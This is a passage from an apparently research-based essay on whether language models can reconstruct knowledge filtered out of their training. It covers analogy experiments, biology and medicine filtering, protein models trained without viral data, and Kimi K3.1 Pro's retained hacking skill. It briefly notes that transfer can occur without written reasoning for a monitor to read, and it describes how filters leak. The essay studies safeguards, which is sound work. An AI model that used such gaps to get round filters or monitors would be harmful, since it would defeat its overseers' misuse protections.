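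Researchers can more easily study where such alignment comes from in a network small enough to train from scratch. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) invented ten objects connected by a set of relations, then connected ten other objects in the same way, so that each object had a counterpart. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the relations and on most of the pairs of counterparts. They then tested whether the networks could name an object's counterpart when that pair had been left out of training.

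The solution has two parts. First, training arranges the two groups of objects in the same shape in the network's embedding space, where a list of numbers gives each object a position. The network then gets from an object to its counterpart by adding a fixed step f:

target ≈ source + f

Suppose a network places the Sun at (1, 2), a planet at (3, 5), an atomic nucleus at (6, 2) and an electron at (8, 5). Adding (5, 0) to the Sun gives the nucleus, and adding it to the planet gives the electron. The same step works for both only because the planet is offset from the Sun by the same amount, (2, 3), as the electron is from the nucleus. If the electron were at (9, 1), a step learned from the Sun and the nucleus would not lead from the planet to the electron.

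Minegishi and colleagues tracked the arrangement by summing the squared distances between counterparts, where hᵢ is the position of object i:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all pairs (i, j) of counterparts

The sum fell during training before the network began to answer correctly. Something similar happened within a single prompt in Gemma 2, a family of ordinary language models, where the sum fell in the later layers while the probability of the right answer rose. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is correlational.

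In the small networks, analogy appeared later in training than chained deduction, such as working out that Alice is Carol's grandmother from the facts that Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father. Analogy was also more fragile. It never appeared when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the objects apart, and it got worse when the researchers made the correspondence between the groups less exact. Making the networks larger did not reliably help. The narrowest almost never learned analogy, medium ones often did, and the widest had more difficulty than the medium ones. Deeper networks also had difficulty until the researchers adjusted how fast they learned, so the training settings caused at least some of the trouble. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about whether larger language models are better at analogy, but they are a reason not to infer skill at analogy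 from skill at deduction.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied a simpler kind of transfer. They asked whether a model will classify a chair as furniture if its training text says that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture. For a much simplified transformer, they proved that learning the shared property makes the internal representations of chair and sofa nearly the same, so whatever the model learns about one applies to the other.

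The proof requires the model to learn the similarity no later than the new fact. If it learns first that a sofa is furniture and only afterwards that the two have a use in common, the representations stay separate and the fact doesn't transfer. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained real language models further on such sentences:

| Model | Everything learned together | New fact last | Similarity last |
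|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The percentages are the share of test cases in which the category carried over. Xu and colleagues point out that they don't measure truth. In their example, a pika has feathers and is a bird, so a finch, which also has feathers, must be a bird too. The conclusion about finches is right, but the premises are false because a pika is a small furry mammal.

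The two studies disagree about how analogy relates to deduction. Minegishi and colleagues regard them as different abilities, because training conditions that destroyed one often left the other intact. Xu and colleagues found that the same alignment that produces analogy can produce two-step deduction, provided the training data include statements that link each intermediate object to itself. GPT-2 made 99.7 percent of the deductions with such statements in its training data and none without them. Both studies used artificial data, and Xu and colleagues' result applies only to deductions made without written reasoning.

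This kind of transfer can happen inside the network, without any written steps for a monitor to read. It requires the training text to mention the chair, along with something it has in common with the sofa. A filter that removed every sentence about chairs would leave the model with no chair to align, but one that removed only the sentences that classify chairs would leave enough for the transfer.

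### Using earlier structure in a new setting

Puzzles with letters or author names show the source and the target side by side. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead had models explore a simulated lock with seven levers and a door. In each attempt, a model moved two levers in order and then tried the door. It had 30 attempts to find all three working combinations. Depending on the lock, the three combinations shared either the same first lever or the same second lever.

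Four models began with no information about earlier locks and worked from text alone. All of them needed fewer attempts on average than the people in an earlier experiment, though the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers then gave the models all three solutions to an earlier lock with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers.

| | Attempts with no earlier lock | Attempts after an earlier lock | Reduction |
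|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −11% |

Only the reductions for people and for Gemini are statistically significant. People found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but no model found its first solution significantly faster. For the second solution, Gemini went from 3.3 attempts to 1.1 and DeepSeek from 7.5 to 5.6, while the other two models showed no reliable gain. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can use an earlier structure only after they have learned from feedback in the new setting which parts correspond. They call the difference from people qualitative and doubt that more scale or data would remove it.

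That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, and 3 of these open the door whichever structure the lock has. Knowing the structure therefore doesn't help on the first attempt, and it becomes really useful only after some levers have responded. The people had also operated earlier locks themselves, whereas the models read a list of solutions, so some of the people's early advantage may have come from practice with the apparatus. Xiang and colleagues mention that the delay could partly reflect the ordinary way models learn from examples in a prompt.

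The models are also out of date, and newer ones cope far better with unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in small game-like environments whose rules they have to discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup.

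A rise that steep within eight months makes a fixed limit on how models handle new settings hard to believe. But it doesn't show whether models can transfer what they know before they get feedback. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player feedback after every action, so the score doesn't separate what the model carried over from what it learned during play. To find out whether current models still need feedback first, researchers would have to repeat Xiang and colleagues' experiment with them.

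A model's ability to rebuild removed knowledge may depend less on needing feedback than on being able to get it. A model with access to a chess program can check at once whether a proposed move is legal, and could correct a poor mapping in seconds. A model that has to answer a single question without tools gets no such correction. The software around a model can also make a large difference, as the 30-point gap between Astra's two scores suggests, so one standard test is not enough to judge what a model can work out.

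### What an analogy can supply

Gentner's main example, the comparison between the atom and the solar system, shows how far analogy can take a reasoner. The nucleus corresponds to the Sun and the electrons to the planets. The Sun attracts the planets and outweighs them, and they revolve around it. These relations depend on one another, so they carry over to the atom together under the systematicity principle. If a planet outweighed the Sun, for example, the Sun would revolve around the planet. The Sun is also hotter than the planets, but its heat plays no part in holding the system together, so that relation does not carry over.

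Even the form of the law carries over. Two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance R attract each other with the force

F = G m₁m₂ / R²

and two charges q₁ and q₂, in suitable units, with the force

F = −q₁q₂ / R²

where a positive value means attraction. Somebody who knew only astronomy could use the first equation to guess that the force inside an atom weakens with the square of the distance. That would be a substantial discovery to get from a comparison.

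The analogy between the solar system and the atom does not supply the atom's numbers. The Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth, while a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Both ratios fit the relation "more massive than", but the second can't be worked out from the first. The charge of the electron has no counterpart in astronomy. Physicists had to measure these quantities, and they couldn't have learned from astronomy how to build the instruments. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory found evidence for the nucleus by preparing a thin gold foil and counting the particles that bounced back from it, a method that physicists also couldn't have learned from astronomy.

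Some of what carries over from the solar system to the atom is wrong. The analogy implies that electrons attract one another as planets do, but they repel one another. It also conflicts with the physics of the time, in which an electric charge moving in a circle gives off radiation. An orbiting electron should therefore have spiralled into the nucleus in far less than a billionth of a second, making stable atoms impossible. A planet can also orbit at any distance, but hydrogen gives off light only in certain colours, which suggested that its electron could have only certain energies. In 1913 Niels Bohr dealt with both problems by proposing that only certain orbits were possible and that an electron in one of them did not radiate. This rule has no counterpart in the solar system, and the constant in it came from the study of heat radiation. Quantum mechanics, which later replaced Bohr's model,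 has no such orbits.

Physicists could find these errors because they already knew that atoms are stable and had measured the colours of hydrogen's light. A model whose developer has removed a subject may have lost the facts it would need to test its analogies about that subject. How much this hinders it depends on what other checks it has. A model that wrongly infers from the French Defence that the Caro-Kann shuts in the bishop can catch the mistake by setting up the position from the rules of chess, which it has kept. A model that infers from the planets that electrons orbit the nucleus could find the problem with radiation if it had kept the theory of electricity, but it would need the old measurements, or a way to make new ones, to learn which colours hydrogen emits.

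## What models can do in fields filtered out of their training

When an unlearned model answers a question about the removed subject, the answer has usually stayed in its weights, as the ease of relearning suggests. A filtered model never learned the subject. If it still does better than chance, it must be using what it learned from other subjects, unless the filter missed something or the prompt revealed the answer.

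### Measuring what carries over

Researchers call the benefit that learning one subject brings to another transfer. Analogy is one form of transfer. Deduction is another, and so are broad skills such as writing working code. To measure transfer into a missing field, researchers train two models in the same way, one on all the text and one on the filtered text, and give both the same test. The result can be expressed as a surviving share:

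surviving share = (filtered score − floor) / (unfiltered score − floor)

The floor is usually the score for blind guessing. Suppose a model trained on all of chess answers 90 percent of four-option questions about the Caro-Kann correctly, and a model trained without the Caro-Kann answers 51 percent correctly. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the surviving share is (51 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 40 percent.

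Filtering errors can inflate this number. GPT-2 picked up French from stray phrases in English documents, and a model that learns more efficiently than GPT-2 could learn more from whatever a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether larger models need more thorough filtering for this reason. Because leaks would only raise the share, a low share is easier to interpret than a high one, which could come from transfer or from leaks.

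The share also means little if the unfiltered model barely learned the field. If that model scores 27 percent, one or two lucky guesses can move the filtered model's share from nothing to half. The share also doesn't distinguish analogy from other kinds of transfer. To separate them, researchers would have to vary what the model keeps, for example by removing the French Defence as well. They can do this when they filter by subject, but not with vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen year and so lose everything later at once.

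### Language models without biology or medicine

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them to remove the biology that WMDP tests. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,500 documents on the subject, and the stricter of two filters dropped every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the milder filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 5 percent. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

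The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Filtering reduced performance in the field to a low level, similar to what the best post-training safeguards achieve. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is weak evidence that models can't rebuild a missing field, because the experiment gave them little chance to. The filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little. A document with two listed terms could be removed even if it was harmless, so the models also lost much of the neighbouring biology they might have reasoned from. They also weren't trained as chatbots, and WMDP doesn't let models write out their reasoning, so a low score shows only that little transfers immediately.

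The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, so they had evidently kept enough general biology and reading skill to understand a passage on a subject filtered out of their training. This supports Shumailov and colleagues' premise that a model can reason from a description of something absent from its training. But finding an answer in a passage is much easier than working it out without one, so the result is little evidence that the models could reconstruct the missing knowledge themselves. *Deep Ignorance* also found that circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, can complement filtering when the prompt supplies the missing information.

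Rathi and Radford kept more of the neighbouring material. They removed medicine but tried to preserve biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their filter judged single tokens, so that one medical sentence wouldn't cause an otherwise harmless document to be discarded. In one version, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them, so it might form some idea of their meaning from the surrounding text. The second version, which produced the 7,000-fold slowdown, prevents this by replacing each medical token with a blank marker.

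On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance, but they did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology, other sciences or the humanities. When asked common health questions in free text, the token-filtered models gave correct answers a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and relevant or coherent ones a quarter as often, while document filtering had a milder effect.

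Medicine is close to biology, so these results are weak evidence against the idea that a model easily rebuilds a subject from a neighbouring one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters has learned only a modest amount of biology and is poor at reasoning. Rathi and Radford had to use an educational collection of training text because, without it, even their largest unfiltered models did badly on the relevant tests. Medical exams also test many details, such as the usual dose of a drug, that nobody could derive from biology alone.

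The filtered models retained some outline of medicine. When Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions, the filtered models generalised this training better than the unfiltered model did. A model that refuses medical questions and answers others must be able to tell the two apart, even if it can't provide much information about medicine.

The slowdown grew with the amount of training computation, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the error on medical text falls as a power of the computation C, so that it equals aC^(−α) for unfiltered models and bC^(−β) for filtered ones. Rathi and Radford report that filtered models improve more slowly, which means that β is smaller than α. If C₀ is the computation with which an unfiltered model matches a filtered one, then

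C / C₀ = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown increases with C. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation would make the slowdown ten times as large. But bC^(−β) also falls as C grows, so the filtered models still get better at predicting medical text. They fall behind only because the unfiltered models improve faster. Someone worried about misuse might care more about what the filtered model can do than about how far it lags.

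A less aggressive filter had a weaker effect at Anthropic. Chen and colleagues found that filtering reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful scientific knowledge by 33 percent, leaving about two thirds of it. Some of the remaining accuracy may be transfer from ordinary chemistry and biology, which the researchers wanted to keep, and some may come from harmful documents that scored just below the filter's threshold. Testing a single filtered model can't show how much each contributed.

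### Proteins from viruses

The most detailed measurement of transfer comes from protein language models, which train on proteins instead of human language. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and since there are 20 common kinds, biologists can write each protein as a string of letters. The model trains on a large collection of these strings by filling in letters that researchers have hidden. Developers already filter the training data as a safeguard, and have released several models trained without large groups of viral proteins.

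Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested data filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which were 0.11 percent of the training entries. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which were 4.8 percent.

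The models were tested in three ways. The first test was the training task itself, filling in hidden letters, on proteins the models hadn't seen. In the second, the models had to rank versions of a protein, each with a single letter changed, by the effect of the mutation. The score is the rank correlation between the model's order and laboratory measurements, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the measurements. The third test used the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of the chain touch each other once the protein folds.

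Maiwald and colleagues calculated the surviving share for mutations from the gain that models make as they grow. Between the smallest and the largest size, unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, while models trained without any viral proteins improved by 0.071:

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 0.36

| Proteins tested | Gain from scale, unfiltered | Gain from scale, filtered | Share kept | 95% interval |
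|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% | 13% to 60% |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% | 96% to 103% |

A model trained without viral proteins still became better at predicting mutations in them as it grew, but it improved about a third as fast as a model trained on them. Much, but not all, of the useful knowledge about viral proteins was specific to viruses.

The interval for viral proteins is wide because it is based on only 31 sets of laboratory measurements, compared with 186 for other proteins. Each model was also trained only once, so the interval doesn't include variation in the share between training runs. The 36 percent figure is for a filter that left close relatives of viral proteins in the data when they came from other organisms. Some of the remaining gain may come from these relatives, and a model trained without them might have kept less of it.

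#### What transferred and what didn't

How well knowledge transferred depended on the task. In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of fitness (how well an altered protein does its job) more than predictions of stability (whether it keeps its shape). This is probably because the same physics determines whether any protein holds together, so a model can learn about stability from bacteria and plants, whereas what a viral protein has to do for the virus is more specific to viruses. Filtering also modestly worsened predictions of contacts between distant parts of a protein, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

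This comparison uses the same model, filter and missing field, and varies only the task. It is therefore better evidence than a comparison between separate studies for the claim that transfer depends on how much the missing field has in common with the remaining training data.

The loss was also uneven across families of viruses. In the largest model, mutation scores fell by 0.124 on average over the 31 sets. Scores for one family, with six sets, fell by 0.342, while the other 25 sets fell by about 0.07 on average. Two of the other families, with 14 sets between them, lost less than 0.02. For letter-filling, filtering did the most damage in the families that unfiltered models predicted best, including the one whose mutation scores fell by 0.342. Unfiltered models may have learned little about the two families with small losses, leaving little for filtering to remove. In that case, the small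 losses wouldn't be evidence that the filtered model had reconstructed those families from other proteins.

When the researchers removed only some virus families, the second-largest model mostly got worse at filling in letters for those families and kept its performance on the others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models needed data from a family to do well on it and didn't readily generalise from other families. This is surprising if one expects near analogies to be easy, because two virus families are much more alike than a virus and a plant.

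However, further training on material the filter allowed did somewhat improve the filtered model's predictions in the removed field. After the largest filtered model was trained to predict mutations using laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only, its score on viral ones rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model, measured before either model had this training. On a separate group of viral measurements, it closed 33 percent of the original gap. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it is fairer to compare the two after both have had it. On the first group of measurements, that gap was about 0.091, down from 0.116, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

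Training on the missing proteins themselves restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model.

#### The gap grows with size

As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the loss from filtering increased as the models grew. The fall in viral mutation scores was statistically clear only in the two largest models, at 0.068 and 0.124. The same happened with letter-filling and with predicted contacts. The gap in letter-filling also widened during training, so longer training might have widened it further. Maiwald and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

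Critics of filtering argue that better models need fewer fragments to reconstruct a subject, so the gap should eventually shrink. These experiments show no sign of that yet, but the trend is weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could work out. A protein model fills in letters in a single pass. It can't write out an argument, look for a similar case or check a guess, so it can benefit from similarity between proteins only if training has already built that similarity into its weights. The language models in these scaling studies were also small.

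### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest. Because the company planned to release the weights publicly, it tried to limit the model's usefulness to attackers. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it removed cybersecurity data from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding.

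Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect measurable. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack data removed | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

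With the predecessor's score as the floor, the surviving share of the gain is

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 0.83

About 83 percent of the improvement from K3 to the unfiltered K3.1 Pro therefore remained after the removal, a far larger share than the protein models kept.

The percentage may understate what the removal achieved, because the model without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, which is close to the maximum. The released model failed twice as many tasks, 19 percent compared with 9.5 percent, and the difference in success rates might have been larger on harder tasks. But the released model still solved about four out of five tasks, so it hasn't lost the skill.

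Outside tests also show that the released model became much better at both security work and programming. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports two cybersecurity scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. From K3 to the released K3.1 Pro, one rose from 58 to 95 percent and the other from 41 to 64 percent. The score on a test of general work at a computer's command line rose from 13 to 67 percent. Nobody ran the uncut version on these tests, so they don't give a surviving share.

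#### Leftover knowledge or general skill

The 83 percent might be explained by transfer from harmless programming. Finding a flaw to repair it and finding one to exploit it both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out where it could go wrong, and testing and revising a guess. A model that practises finding and repairing flaws thousands of times should therefore also get better at exploiting them.

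But K3.1 Pro isn't a filtered model in the same sense as the protein models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the main phase. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company removed security material at two later stages, mid-training (which uses selected text) and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success). K3.1 Pro therefore started with everything K3 had already learned about security.

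K3's score of 33.3 percent doesn't show how much residual knowledge of software flaws it had. K3 may have known a great deal but lacked the persistence and skill with tools to apply it over many steps. Later training on ordinary programming would then have supplied what was missing, and most of the 81 percent would be due to residual knowledge. Or K3 may have known relatively little, in which case general coding skill would account for most of the 81 percent.

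A chess player who has read about the Caro-Kann opening but calculates badly will play it well after a coach drills them in calculation, even if the coach avoids the opening. A second player who has never heard of the Caro-Kann might find good moves in the same positions after the same drills. If both win, we can't tell from the results which of them had read about the opening.

Moonshot's comparison can't show whether coding skill or K3's stored knowledge explains the result, because both versions started from K3. A cleaner experiment would train a base model from scratch without security material, then give it the same later training in general programming. If that model also scored near 80 percent, coding skill would be enough to explain the result. If it scored much lower, K3's stored knowledge would be the better explanation.

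The test also helped the model. Maier writes that the model gets three tries and receives the program's source code and a short hint, so some of the information it needs comes from the prompt. The model could also run its attempts and see whether they worked, feedback the protein models never had.

Maier adds that Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. The company found that hacking ability rose steadily as later training expanded, and traced it to security content in the general training text and security tasks among the practice tasks. Removing both lowered the score by only 9.5 percentage points, so what remained in K3's weights or in the general programming tasks was enough for most of the test.

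### How far the missing field overlaps with the rest

The experiments give very different results:

| Model | What developers removed | Stage of training | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | From the start | Close to nothing on two medical exams |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters (Maiwald and colleagues) | Viral proteins | From the start | 36% of the gain from scale in predicting mutations |
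| Anthropic's model (Chen and colleagues) | Harmful scientific text | From the start | About 67% of the lead over guessing |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin) | Cyberattack material | Later stages only | 83% of the gain over K3 |

Overlap with harmless skills may explain this order. Medical exams ask for many facts that appear only in medical text. Viral proteins obey the same physics as other proteins but do different jobs. Attacking software takes largely the same skill as maintaining it, so a developer who keeps a model's maintenance skill also keeps most of its attack skill. Barez and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and capability would also predict this.

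Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern in the wider literature. They report that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it removes an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering out a niche topic leaves many closely related topics in the training data, while filtering out a whole domain removes those too. Casper and colleagues leave open how well filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two are closely entwined.

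Filtering has also failed with a large language model. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, who found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The successes with small models may therefore not carry over to large ones, but the result doesn't show why the filter did so little. The removed subject might have overlapped too much with the remaining data, the filter might have missed too many documents, or the model might have reasoned well enough to make up for the loss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of how a developer filters, and complain that published descriptions of models often omit how much data the developer removed.

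The same uncertainty affects the comparison in the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro was tested in a different field from the small models, but it also differs in size, in its ability to reason and use tools, and in having only its later training filtered. Each of these differences could raise the surviving share. The scores also can't be converted into one another, since they include a rank correlation, a lead over guessing and a success rate near its ceiling. Overlap is the best-supported explanation, because transfer also varied by task within a single protein model, where size and filtering couldn't explain the difference. We don't know how much of the gap between 36 and 83 percent overlap explains.

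The overlap explanation also becomes circular if the only evidence that two fields overlap is that ability in the removed field survives filtering. To use overlap to predict what will survive, a developer would need to measure it beforehand. One way is to choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous field, train small models with and without its neighbouring fields, and see how much each neighbour contributes. Another is to train a model further on a neighbouring subject and record how much it improves in the missing one, as Maiwald and colleagues did with non-viral measurements. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge, in realistic settings, from data that has passed a filter.

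## Whether models can reach results missing from their training

Most models trained on filtered data have been poor reasoners, so they are weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could rebuild. A fairer test gives a model a problem that requires reasoning and whose answer can't have been in its training data. Some researchers do this by training models only on old text. Others invent worlds with different laws of physics, or set problems that no human has solved.

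### Models trained on old text

A vintage model should know nothing discovered after its cutoff year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

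Modern programming languages did not exist in 1930, but Levine and colleagues tested vintage models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. The prompt included a few finished Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts.

One exercise supplies a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for the function that decodes it. This is the part of the encoder that does the work:

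`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

Talkie's decoder has this instead:

`chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

The command `ord` turns a letter into a number, `chr` turns a number back into a letter, and `% 26` makes the alphabet start again after z. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the two functions are

encode(x) = (x + 5) mod 26

decode(y) = (y − 5) mod 26

The encoder shifts each letter forward, turning "chess" into "hmjxx", and the decoder shifts each letter back. In this analogy, the encoder is the source and the decoder is the target. Each part of one has a counterpart in the other, and only the direction of the shift differs. Talkie could have learned from old arithmetic books that subtraction undoes addition, and the prompt supplied the Python.

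Levine and colleagues write that this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a one-character change could also be lucky. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of its attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Talkie was also given the source, like the students whom Gick and Holyoak told to use the fortress story.

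All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. Their modern twins did far better, as expected given how much code web text contains. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training compute.

On other tests, talkie came close to its twin in language and simple arithmetic but did worse in knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. Levine and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the subjects old books cover and to bad scans. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

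Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Existing vintage models are too weak for a fair attempt. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a set of harder school science questions. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1900, scored 23.9 percent, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. Talkie scored 35.6 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6 percent. GPT-1900's failure to reach relativity would therefore be weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could do. If it did produce something that sounded like relativity, later text leaking into its training data would be a more likely explanation than reasoning.

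Modern wording explains some of the weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in older English, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 percent, while the score of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. On the rewritten test, talkie scored 52.3 percent, almost as high as Qwen3-4B.

Later facts also get into old corpora. Luo and colleagues trained a model on text dated before 1914 and found that it had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to periodicals and other series that the library had catalogued under the year of the first volume. Talkie has also learned something about the Second World War and the United Nations. Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models to judge talkie's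 answers and to talk with it, and GPT-1900 was trained on answers written by a modern model.

When Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about events after their cutoffs, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 percent of the events, even under lenient marking. But talkie, the best of these models at recalling history, correctly described and dated only 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff. A model that can't recall most of its training data may have been trained on text about a later event and still be unable to recall it.

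### Invented and disguised worlds

Modern models reason much better than vintage ones, but their training data covers nearly everything, so experimenters have to disguise the problem or invent a new one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test with five scientific disputes, three from history and two invented. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model two rival explanations for each dispute and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted what was already known, as Einstein did when he dropped Lorentz's aether. They then replaced every name with a meaningless label, and in another version also left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

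| Dispute | With names | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The paper concludes that on these disputes the model behaved as though it were recalling the history rather than judging the explanations. Renaming did not disguise relativity because its formula contains 1/√(1 − v²), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

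The invented disputes don't fit that conclusion well, because they showed the largest fall even though the model can't have read about them. Ordinary names can prompt recall, but they also convey meaning. Someone who hears that "dust" may be dimming a star can use what they know about dust to work out what to expect, but gets no such help from "entity B". Renaming may therefore make a problem harder to reason about, as well as hiding where it came from. The model was also small and dates from 2025.

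*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model was given 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of how things behave in a world with different physics. It had to infer the rules, state them precisely, use them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and review its own work. A run passed only if the first three steps succeeded.

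| World | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World, with altered laws in four areas of physics | 0 of 15 |

A pass requires every step to succeed, so the pass rate understates how well models do on individual steps. If each step had the same independent chance of success, a pass rate of 40 percent would mean each step succeeded about 74 percent of the time.

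In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. The simplest of the three worlds shows how this can happen. Let a constant force F push an object of mass m from rest for a time t. The distance it travels is

d = (F/m) t, where force equals mass times velocity

d = ½ (F/m) t², in ordinary physics

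In both equations, the object goes further if the push lasts longer. Doubling the time doubles the distance in the invented world but quadruples it in ours. A model that mixes up the two equations gives a sensible qualitative answer but a wrong number.

The models were also bad at finding such errors. When they reviewed their own work in runs that contained an error, they reported none at least two thirds of the time. They could not test their predictions by experiment, so an error could carry over from one step to the next.

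*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write down the equation that governs a simulator. The simulators are based on 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. Each law or relation has one simulator that follows it and another that follows an altered version, for example with a different exponent. Depending on the run, the model receives no measurements, four measurements that it didn't choose, or the results of experiments that it designs itself.

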